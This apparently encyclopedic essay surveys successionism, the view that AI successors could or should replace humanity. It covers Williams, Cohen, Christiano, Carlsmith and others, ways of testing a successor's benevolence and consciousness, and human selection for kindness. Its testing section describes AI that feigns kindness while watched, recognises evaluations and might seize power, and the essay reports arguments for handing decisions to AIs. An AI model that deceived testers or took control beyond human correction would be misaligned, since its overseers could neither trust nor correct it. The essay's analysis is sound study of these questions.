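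A total utilitarian might accept a violent replacement if the successors were happy enough. Accepting it would require a much stronger principle than Shiller's, one that allowed killing eight billion people for the sake of beings who don't yet exist.

Kulveit complains that successionists often switch between two claims. When challenged, they say that some form of succession may happen one day and could even be desirable, which is easy to defend. At other times they suggest that the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. This is much harder to defend, because the competition described earlier could produce successors that are neither happy nor peaceful.

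Voluntary decline can also be hard to tell from dispossession. If artificial beings could outbid humans for land and electricity, young couples might be unable to afford children. Each couple would make its own decision, and nobody would have used force. The number of working horses fell in a similar way, largely because people stopped breeding animals they no longer needed. Shiller wants humanity's resources to go to artificial beings, but this would be voluntary only if people who wanted children kept enough to raise them.

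### Loyalty to one's own kind

Shiller suspects that our attachment to our species is a bias, like favouring our own race or sex. Critics usually call this bias speciesism. Bernard Williams gave the best-known reply to this charge in *The Human Prejudice* (2006).

Williams began by rejecting the idea that anything matters from the point of view of the universe. He argued that people who favour humans need only think humans are more important to us, not that humans are more important absolutely, as critics of speciesism sometimes suppose. He also denied that this preference is structured like racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware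 they are.

Williams tested this by imagining aliens who are kind, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices, along with some of our culture. Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. He thought this was a coherent ethical idea that we already use whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the question he thought would then remain, "Which side are you on?", and applies his argument to hostile aliens.

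If Williams was right that the universe has no preferences for us to frustrate, Sutton is mistaken to talk about holding it back. Landymore notices a related tension in treating humans as expendable while giving them a vital cosmic role as the makers of something better. But Shiller's argument doesn't depend on anyone having a cosmic role, because it appeals to the well-being of those who would exist.

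Williams also objected to impartial concern for well-being, at least when it means concern about suffering. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an ideal observer who is aware of all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams argued that anyone who really took in that much suffering would find it unbearable and would annihilate the planet if they could. He concluded that our sympathies make sense only as part of a human life. A successionist could reply that being impartial doesn't require feeling everything at once, just as a doctor can work out which of two treatments would relieve more pain without feeling any of it.

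*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against several further objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argues that speciesism resembles racism more closely than Williams allowed, and that species membership is arbitrary. He also objects that Williams relied on internalism, a disputed theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. If internalism is wrong, people might have a reason to make way for better beings they don't care about. Even if it is right, loyalty to humanity gives a reason to those who feel it, but perhaps not to Sutton.

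Successionists can also dispute who counts as "us". If artificial minds grew up speaking our languages and telling our stories, some people might feel more loyalty to them than to human strangers.

People can object to a violent takeover without being loyal to the human species. It is wrong to kill people who want to live, whatever they are made of, so it isn't speciesist to not want machines to kill you. The charge of speciesism applies only to someone who would also object to a peaceful succession that everyone involved had chosen.

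### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason to preserve humanity that isn't speciesist, since it applies to anything valuable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought that someone who happily destroyed a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be treating the original as a mere container for value.

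He gave three reasons for this bias. We can value something as the particular thing it is. We can value it because of its relation to us, as people value the house they grew up in. And we should accept some things as given instead of shaping them to our wishes.

On this view, humanity may be worth keeping even if other beings would have better lives. The same bias would protect artificial minds once they existed. Shiller's principle would protect them much less. If somebody later found a much better design, they would have to be replaced in turn, and this would continue until lives were about as good as they could be.

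Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that Cohen's bias was not absolute, so a big enough improvement could outweigh it. Shiller's thesis concerns lives that are "significantly better" than ours. Successionists can also try to include the loss of humanity in their calculations. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, explains that people who judge actions by their results can account for many of Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. The end of humanity would then be a large loss, which the benefits might or might not outweigh. But Sass grants that we may have a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create more value of the same kind.

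In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) gives another explanation of Cohen's bias, arguing that people become attached to things that are part of their lives and that breaking these attachments is painful. This is a strong reason to oppose a sudden end to humanity, but a weaker reason to oppose a decline over many centuries if each generation grew up among artificial beings and became attached to them instead.

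Cohen's bias gives little reason to resist gradual change, as long as what was valuable survives. English speakers of a thousand years ago wouldn't understand us, but nobody destroyed their language. Dwindling is harder to judge because it wouldn't kill anyone but could end thousands of languages, religions and family traditions. Shiller's small human communities would preserve the species, but probably only a fraction of its cultures.

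### Who would be harmed?

Shiller's argument seems to fail on the person-affecting view. Artificial beings who never exist don't miss anything, so nobody wrongs them by using the Earth's resources for humans instead.

Shiller would answer that this argument would also excuse ruining the climate, because people born into a ruined climate couldn't complain either if they owed their existence to the choices that ruined it. He calls the view that we owe little to future generations extreme and says it has few adherents. Someone could hold a more moderate view, on which we must avoid creating miserable lives but needn't create happy ones. That view would condemn a policy that led to many wretched lives, but not one that led to good lives that could have been much better. People who think the second policy is also wrong would still have to explain why Shiller's principle doesn't follow.

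The person-affecting view also gives almost no reason to preserve humanity in the long term. If artificial beings who never exist lose nothing, then neither do human great-grandchildren who never exist. On this view, if humanity dwindled voluntarily, the only people harmed would be living people who would have liked it to continue, or who would be lonely or badly cared for at the end. Gradual change might harm nobody. The view does give very strong reasons against killing or dispossessing people alive today, whatever their successors are like.

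### A new humanism

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel calls for "a new humanism" before the successionists win. She quotes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Carson's goal is similar to Altman's promise, and it treats the choice as a political one that people can still make.

A successionist can reply that a tool has no interests, but a conscious mind does. If artificial minds could suffer, keeping them as tools might be a serious wrong, and humanists who ignored this would deserve the charge of speciesism. Kulveit, who strongly opposes successionism, also thinks humanists shouldn't simply deny that AI systems could ever matter morally. He expects that position to weaken as AI systems start to argue for themselves. Insisting that machines will never do what humans can won't help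 either.

Humanists could instead accept that artificial minds may matter and still deny that humans should disappear. Kulveit's own suggestions support this position. He argues that humans are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually or together, so they should become wiser before deciding whether to hand over the future. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace humans are force and trickery. One commenter on his essay objected that even if humans had reached their limits, most would still not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing. Another thought that waiting for wiser humans was unrealistic because AI is improving much faster than people are.

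### What people say about extinction

In a study of public attitudes to human extinction, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second difference means judging extinction uniquely bad, because that difference involves only a quarter as many deaths as the first.

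Schubert and colleagues gave different groups different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded people that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the last, humanity would go on to a future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people whose main cause was reducing risks to humanity's existence. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

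| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

People evidently care about how good the lost future would have been. But in every version of the question about people, any future belongs to humans, so we can't tell from the results whether people want the future to be happy, as Shiller does, or want it to be ours, as Williams might have expected. A better test would add an outcome in which humans die out and artificial minds go on to enjoy the wonderful future. The sterility version comes closest to dwindling, since it kills nobody, but the people in it didn't choose to be childless. The difference between the American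 results for the sterility version and the basic question could also be due to chance.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 to 70% of people in three American and Chinese surveys thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 6.5 and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest said neither. The most popular reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. A peaceful successor that kept our knowledge would avoid the pain and preserve much of the progress. It would satisfy the duty to future generations only if artificial beings count as future generations.

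### Does successionism spread because it comforts?

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it comforts people, whether or not it is true. Many people who work on AI have heard that it might be catastrophic and keep building it, but they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of extinction, anxious to be on the winning side, and used to thinking that technology makes life better. He expects ideas that relieve these tensions to spread, and successionism relieves all of them at once, because if it is true, the builders are heroes, history is on their side, and the future will be good.

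This is plausible, but his essay gives examples rather than measurements. One commenter doubted that successionists feel any such tension, and suggested that most assume progress is good and never seriously consider the dangers. A survey could help settle this, for instance by checking whether AI researchers who worry more about catastrophe are also more likely to welcome replacement.

Even if Kulveit is right, the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. A sick person may believe in a treatment because the alternative is frightening, and the treatment may still work. We find out by testing it, and we can assess Shiller's argument by examining its premises. Kulveit acknowledges this limit of his method. He sets aside the truth of successionism for most of the essay and puts his arguments against it in an appendix. But his explanation can weaken the evidence from popularity. If many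 AI researchers came to favour replacement because it was comforting, their agreement would tell us little about whether they were right.

The other side's views can be explained in the same way. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that someone could write much the same about the AI safety movement, and Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about it. Lanier told Price that many AI researchers already explain their opponents' views this way, as the result of a "mind virus" that makes people favour humans over AI. Evolution is an even simpler explanation for that preference, since ancestors who cared about their own children left more descendants than those who didn't.

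## What would make a successor benevolent, and could anyone tell?

People who hope something better will follow humanity disagree about what "better" means. Shiller judged successors mainly by their well-being, but happy beings can still be cruel or indifferent to others. A benevolent successor would care about the welfare of others, including the humans it followed. Most published standards for a successor use criteria other than benevolence.

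### What the proposals ask for

Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor" as one that would surpass the whole human race in capability, intelligence, power to survive and, as a result, moral value. Elsewhere, Faggella says it must be conscious and must keep creating itself, developing new powers and new kinds of value without end. He calls this second trait autopoiesis, a term from biology for the way living things continually build and maintain themselves. His podcast, The Trajectory, has run at least 21 interviews about which posthuman minds "deserve to steer the future".

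Neither trait involves kindness to humans. Faggella told Sutner that he expects us to "fade out" soon after AI overtakes us, and that we might at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out". His definition also derives moral value from capability, much as Spencer derived "better" from "more evolved". In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes several ways a being could matter more than a human. It might feel greater pleasures, reason better, or flourish more fully in activities such as friendship. But a being with an immense capacity for pleasure could have a strong claim on our concern without caring about us.

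Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in 2018, when he asked which AIs would make good successors even if they weren't trying to do what humans want. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* notes that he separated whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning that it can be wronged, from whether it wants things that are good. Christiano thought the second mattered far more for the long-run future. He worried that compassionate people would slide from caring about an AI's welfare to approving of whatever it did.

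He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. His guess for unaligned AIs in general was much lower. He thought they might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them, though he could see himself revising this figure to zero or above 90% after more thought.

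People who expect to like whatever AIs do often compare them to children. Christiano replied that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that pessimists rely on a stereotype too, the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Both sides argue from analogy, and whether an AI successor would be benevolent probably depends on how people build it.

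To show that some unaligned AIs would qualify, Christiano imagined simulating evolution until it produced a civilisation, then giving that civilisation the real world only if it would make the same offer to others. This test selects for generosity to strangers, which is much closer to benevolence than anything in Faggella's standard. But he was mainly asking what successors would do with other stars and galaxies, and he set aside what would happen to people on Earth.

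The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), would be more willing to accept successors if they were conscious, existed as many distinct individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He doesn't expect competition to guarantee any of this. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, because physics is useful for making paperclips, but music may be a side effect of how human brains work. He also doesn't expect humans to pass on these traits by merging with AIs. He points to chess, where teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, but the humans then stopped adding anything.

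Alexander also wants successors not to replace us by force. He thinks resisting an alien fleet that came to kill everyone and take the Earth would be no more "specieist" than it was racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. This condition protects humans' lives, liberty and property, but it requires restraint rather than kindness. Successors who never attacked anyone could still outbid humans for farmland, or watch a famine without helping.

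Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, also from 2024, asks how humans and AIs should treat each other if they want different things. One essay uses the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska until one killed him, to warn that the other side may not return our gentleness. Another argues that humans should be nicer than a paperclip maximizer to agents who don't share their values, by giving some weight to what those agents want, respecting their boundaries, and living beside them in peace. If we hold successors to the same standard, they must be kind to humans but needn't share our tastes.

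Carlsmith adds that the usual reasons for fearing an AI with slightly different values apply to people too. No two people, given the power to remake the universe, would want exactly the same result. Good conduct towards others is therefore a more realistic requirement than complete agreement on values. But it offers less guidance on what successors should do where they have no neighbours, since they could respect every human boundary and still fill their own galaxies with misery or with nothing worthwhile.

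### Three successors that divide the standards

A civilisation of conscious machines could spread across the galaxy, composing symphonies and inventing new senses, and still freeze the Earth by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. The machines might have nothing against humans and never have considered us. They would satisfy both of Faggella's conditions, and might satisfy Christiano's if their symphonies were good enough, but they would fail Alexander's and Carlsmith's. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that cared about us even slightly could leave a gap in the collectors. For people on Earth, the first small amount of kindness may matter more than a large increase beyond it.

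A machine might cure diseases, prevent wars and keep lonely people company without experiencing anything. Whether it counts as benevolent depends on whether caring requires feeling, and the people it looks after might never notice that it feels nothing. Faggella would reject it as a successor. Christiano might not, because its goals are good, even though nobody can wrong it. The danger is that if people later stopped having children, the machine would eventually have no one left to look after. Alexander thinks the permanent loss of consciousness might be a total loss.

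A third machine is conscious, shares most people's views about health, friendship, beauty and truth, and governs by them. Nobody can vote it out. It is benevolent in the usual sense, because it cares about human welfare, but it is also a despot. The right to liberty that Alexander describes and the respect for boundaries that Carlsmith describes both seem to rule it out. People who think self-government is part of living well would say it doesn't fully share human values.

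In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a similar future, in which wise AIs would make nearly all high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous than people, much cleverer, and fast enough to keep up with events. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to someone else, and adds that on some views a political system should be judged by its decisions rather than by who makes them. But voters can take power back at the next election. Since any ruler might turn out to be wrong, one that people can dismiss is much safer than an equally wise one they can't.

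### Good behaviour and good motives

Whichever standard people choose, they will have to check whether a real system meets it. Watching how the system behaves is not enough, because an AI that cares about people and one that only wants people to trust it will both behave well while anyone is watching.

Suppose testers think that an AI is equally likely to be kind or pretending, and that a kind one would always pass their test. A pass then raises the probability of kindness from 50% to 91% if a pretender would give itself away nine times in ten, but only to 53% if it would do so one time in ten. More capable pretenders make fewer mistakes, so a pass is the weakest evidence of kindness in the systems most able to become our successors.

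AI systems can already recognise some tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models whether transcripts came from evaluations or ordinary use. The models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. An AI could also mislead us without scheming. It might have learned to enjoy human approval, and be kind only as long as there are humans to approve of it.

Christiano was especially worried about AIs that companies optimise to seem sympathetic. An automated PepsiCo might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted its feelings would look like a monster. Bentham's Bulldog writes that AIs are already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people", which may well be true of their conversation. But developers train chatbots to converse pleasantly, so their pleasantness is weak evidence about what they would do with power.

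Bentham's Bulldog would want stronger evidence before any handoff. It might come from AIs behaving well in important situations where they had a real chance to misbehave, or from researchers reading AIs' motives from their internal workings. The second method could catch an AI that pretends to be benevolent without ever slipping up, but only if researchers know how to recognise a motive inside a machine. They can now find some concepts in a model's internal activity and change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them, but they can't yet list all of a large model's motives.

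### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests without doing anything harmful. If it fails each test with probability *p*, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

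The true number might be zero, but the tests can't establish that. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 3/*n* after any large number *n* of clean tests. Testers would need three billion clean tests to bring the limit down to one expected failure in a billion uses.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the tests resemble real use. The most important situations, in which an AI could seize power and keep it, should be rare. If they make up one use in a million, 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary use have a 99% chance of including none. Testers can stage such situations, but a capable AI may notice the staging. People may also have no way to correct a successor once it is in charge, whereas a company can correct a chatbot that gives bad advice.

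### Tests for consciousness

Behaviour is an even worse guide to consciousness. Chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so they can describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues suggested looking instead at how a system works. They drew 14 "indicator properties" of consciousness from several scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so one indicator is a mechanism for this kind of broadcasting. The more indicators a system has, the stronger a candidate for consciousness it is. They found no strong candidates among the systems they examined, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

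Butlin, Long and colleagues published a shorter version of the method in 2025, and it is probably the most influential approach. It relies on two disputed assumptions. The first is that the theories are roughly right about humans. In 2025 a large collaboration tested global workspace theory against a major rival by recording the brain activity of 256 people. Some of each theory's predictions succeeded and others failed.

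The other assumption is that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, a system could have all 14 indicators and not be conscious.

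One version of this argument is that consciousness requires autopoiesis, the trait Faggella borrowed from biology, and that AI systems lack it. Schwitzgebel disputes both claims in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*. He sees no reason why consciousness should require a system to build and maintain itself, and he describes how engineers could design a standard AI system that did so in a minimal way. This suggests that autopoiesis would be a poor test of consciousness, since engineers could easily satisfy it, though it doesn't show that such a system would be conscious. Some of the indicators are also too easy to satisfy. A small program could have a simple broadcasting mechanism, and few people would think it had feelings.

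Other recent work has tested whether AI systems can report on their own internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in the internal activity of the company's models and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the planted concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence of some self-monitoring, which certain theories connect with consciousness, but a system could monitor itself without feeling anything. In January 2026 Derek Shiller, who made the case for artificial replacement, and several colleagues published a model that combines many kinds of evidence and theories of consciousness. They concluded that the evidence was against the chatbots of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively.

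Nobody can currently certify whether a successor would be conscious, which also makes it hard for testers to know how they should treat it. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also keeping them from threatening humanity. Deceiving a system with staged temptations, or rewriting its motives when it fails, might be a sensible precaution if the system is unconscious but a serious wrong if it is conscious. Developers could try to avoid this problem by building only unconscious machines, but Faggella and Alexander wouldn't want those as successors.

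### Are present humans fit to judge?

Even with perfect tests, people might test for the wrong values. Aristotle defended slavery as natural, and in 1800 it was still legal in much of the world. If the Athenians had built a successor that permanently shared their values, slavery might never have ended. Future people may be as shocked by something we accept, perhaps the way we treat farm animals, as we are by slavery.

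The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that we are probably taking part in some great wrong without realising it. One reason is that nearly every earlier society did. Another is that there are many ways to go wrong. If a society faces ten independent moral questions and has a 90% chance of getting each right, it has only a 35% chance of getting them all right.

Moral change isn't always improvement, though. We think our views are better than those of 1800 partly because we judge them by our own standards, and someone from 1800 might see only decline. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the less a civilisation resembles humans as we know them, the less able we are to judge it. He concludes that we should make sure humanity remains human. This would prevent some disasters, but our difficulty in judging unfamiliar beings doesn't show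 that their lives are worthless. Alexander's happier successors, for example, make art that we can't understand, as a caveman couldn't understand James Joyce.

Bentham's Bulldog would rather ask the AIs, since they could be much better philosophers than we are. Suppose a very intelligent AI announced that we ought to replace everyone with vast numbers of barely happy minds. It might have made a moral discovery, or its training might have gone wrong. The more its conclusions differed from ours, the harder it would be to tell which had happened.

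### Choosing under moral uncertainty

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right shouldn't simply pick the most likely one and choose its ideal successor. Consider two that would fill the same part of space. The first would create 1,000 billion people with a well-being of 1 each, and the second 50 billion people with a well-being of 10 each. The total view adds these up. A critical-level view holds that an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being exceeds some level, say 2, so it subtracts 2 from each life before adding:

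| Successor | Total view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| Many barely happy people | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Fewer, happier people | 500 | 400 |

If a chooser finds the two theories equally plausible and can compare their scores, the first successor has an expected value of 0 and the second has 450. The second is therefore better, even though it achieves only half of what would be best on the total view. Philosophers disagree about whether such scores are comparable, which is one reason some prefer a moral parliament, where delegates for each theory bargain. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example with 50% of the seats for the total view, 30% for the person-affecting view and 20% for critical-level views.

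These parties might reach a deal more easily than expected. The person-affecting party mostly wants living people to be safe, while the other two care mainly about the enormous numbers of people who could live elsewhere. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans keep the nearby resources and that successors use distant space for whatever is most valuable. Keeping the Sun would take up only one of the Virgo Supercluster's trillions of stars. The deal would also insure against a mistake about consciousness, because humans are the only candidates who know they are conscious.

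Another precaution is to put off the final choice. Christiano thought people should prefer an aligned AI even if they could build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned one would let them keep thinking. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends that people aim first for "viatopia", a good intermediate state from which they could go on to many possible futures, instead of directly for utopia. Bentham's Bulldog also wants to avoid fixing today's values forever, but doubts that people who stayed in charge would think hard about morality or act on unwelcome answers.

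If a successor can change its moral views, it is harder to be confident that it will stay benevolent. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to change their values when they meet good arguments, but such an AI might reason itself out of being kind. Even if we could test its present motives perfectly, we would then know little about what it would want in a thousand years. An AI with fixed values would be more predictable, but it would preserve our moral mistakes. MacAskill favours giving AIs "prosocial drives" instead of a particular moral view. Such a successor might keep its concern for others while revising its beliefs about what is good for them, though nobody yet knows how to make one part of a mind permanent and let the rest change.

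## Can humans direct their own biological evolution towards benevolence?

Most people already have some of the "prosocial drives" that MacAskill would like to give AIs, though some have much more than others. If genes cause part of that difference, humans could try to make their descendants kinder by choosing who has children, which embryos to implant or which genes to edit. The successor would then be a changed humanity. Whether this could work depends on how fast selection can change people, how well kindness responds to it, and who chooses.

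### Selection still acts on people

Modern medicine hasn't ended natural selection, because people still have different numbers of children. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, measured its effect in Iceland. They used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, to predict how long people stay in education. Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer, mainly because they started families later. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ. For IQ it is 15 points.) The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take about 1,000 years.

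The score predicts less than 4% of the variation in education. If the genes it leaves out follow the same trend as those it includes, Kong and colleagues estimate that the genetic decline could be lowering IQ by 0.3 points per decade. But between 1932 and 1978, average IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade, probably because people's environments changed. The environment therefore seems to have raised scores about ten times as fast as selection could be lowering them.

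British data show a similar pattern. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, tested 33 polygenic scores in about 410,000 people and found that people whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education and better health tended to have fewer children. The effects were small and strongest among people with low incomes and little schooling, and many reversed among women who became mothers later. They argue that a high wage makes children more affordable but also makes time off work more expensive, and that the second effect is stronger for poorer people.

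The direction of selection can also change as a society changes. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that the wealthiest men in English wills had nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. After industrialisation, people with higher incomes generally came to have fewer children than people with lower incomes.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Variants that now predict more years of schooling became more common, which raised the average genetic score for schooling by 0.63 standard deviations in 10,000 years. Iceland's recent decline is about 16 times as fast, if the two scores are comparable. Nobody went to school for most of those 10,000 years,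 so selection must have favoured some other trait, which Akbari and colleagues could not identify.

These results show that selection on human behaviour is slow, that its direction can reverse within a few generations, and that nobody controls it, but none of them concerns kindness.

### What breeding could do

Deliberate selection can be much faster. Animal breeders predict its effect with the breeder's equation, which is a special case of the Price equation:

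R = h²S

S is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. R is how far the children's average exceeds the original population's average.

Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.4 and only people in the top half for that trait become parents. If the trait follows a bell curve, the top half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, so their children average 0.4 × 0.80, or 0.32 standard deviations, above it. The rest of the parents' advantage comes from upbringing, luck and other things that children don't inherit. Three generations of this would raise the average by nearly one standard deviation. In Iceland, the education score moved by only about 0.03 standard deviations per generation.

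But to get this result, a government would have to stop half the population from having children. If 1% of people took part, the average would rise by only 0.003.

Breeders also have to measure the trait they want. A farmer can weigh a cow's milk, but people who knew that a kindness test would decide whether they could have children would have a strong reason to cheat. Suppose the test score and actual kindness both have a heritability of 0.4, but the genes behind them overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.3. Selecting the top half on the test would then raise actual kindness by about 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 if breeders could select on kindness itself.

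### The tame foxes

The best evidence that friendliness can be bred comes from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. His team reached into each fox's cage, watched how it reacted, and bred from the calmest, about 10% of each generation according to *Human Social Evolution*. Within ten generations, some foxes were seeking human attention. The team also bred a separate line for aggression. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* reports that after more than 40 generations, genetic differences make the two lines behave very differently.

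The tame foxes became famous for other changes, such as floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness had produced this whole "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that many domestic animals supposedly share. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding them since the 1880s. Most of the traits had already appeared there, and some of the foxes were friendly enough for a breeder to pose with one in his arms in 1922. The traits were also fairly rare. Only 9% of the selected foxes had curled tails, compared with 1% of the unselected ones, and a difference like that can arise by chance in a small population.

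Other researchers are divided over Lord's critique. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a larger difference between the skulls of farmed and wild foxes than between those of tame and other farmed foxes, which supports Lord's account, though the samples were small. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* argues that Lord's criteria are so strict that they exclude traits nearly all domestic animals share. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start, also disputed the critique.

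Lord and colleagues accept that selection changed the foxes' behaviour, so their critique doesn't undermine the main result. They argue that the change was quick because the founding foxes already varied genetically in how they reacted to people. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

Humans also vary in temperament, so selection could probably make us calmer. But Belyaev's foxes became friendly towards the species that controlled their breeding. A programme that bred people to please its managers might produce obedience rather than concern for others. It might also change traits that nobody was watching. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026) explain in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* that Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which breeders pursue a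 definite goal, from "unconscious" selection, which changes a breed in ways they never intended. He thought unconscious selection might be the more powerful of the two.

### Did humans tame themselves?

The anthropologists Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham think that something like Belyaev's experiment happened to our ancestors without a breeder. Hare argues that friendlier people cooperated better and so left more descendants. Wrangham proposes a harsher mechanism in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), in which groups of men used language to plan the killing of violent bullies. Over thousands of generations, this would have removed genes for hot-tempered aggression. Both cite as evidence that modern humans have smaller faces and brow ridges than earlier humans, a difference that resembles changes in some domestic animals.

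If the domestication syndrome is doubtful, this resemblance is weak evidence. Faces could also have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer food. *Human Social Evolution* contrasts self-domestication with self-control. Because life in cooperative groups required restraint, people may have become better at controlling their anger without becoming less prone to it. Fossils can't easily distinguish these explanations, since both predict calmer behaviour.

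Even if Wrangham is right, selection made humans only partly benevolent. He thinks it reduced hot-tempered aggression but not planned aggression, which the executions themselves required. This would make humans unusual both in how peaceful they are face to face and in how well they organise wars.

### How well do genes predict kindness?

Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. When twins describe their own altruism, researchers often attribute between a third and a half of the variation to genes. The figure tends to be lower when generosity costs the twins money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2009) gave Swedish twins money they could share and attributed about 20% of the variation in giving to genes. With a heritability of 0.2, if only the more generous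 half of people had children, generosity would rise by 0.16 standard deviations per generation, instead of the 0.32 expected with a heritability of 0.4.

It is much easier to show that genes matter than to identify which ones. Early reports linked generosity to single genes, such as those for the receptors of the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, but many failed to replicate. In 2018 Varun Warrier and colleagues searched the DNA of 46,861 people who had filled in an empathy questionnaire. They estimated that common variants together account for about 11% of the variation in questionnaire scores. That is roughly the upper limit on what a genetic score built from those variants could predict, and in practice it would predict much less, because each variant's effect is tiny and hard to measure. It would also predict how people describe their own empathy, which may not match how they treat others.

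### Choosing embryos

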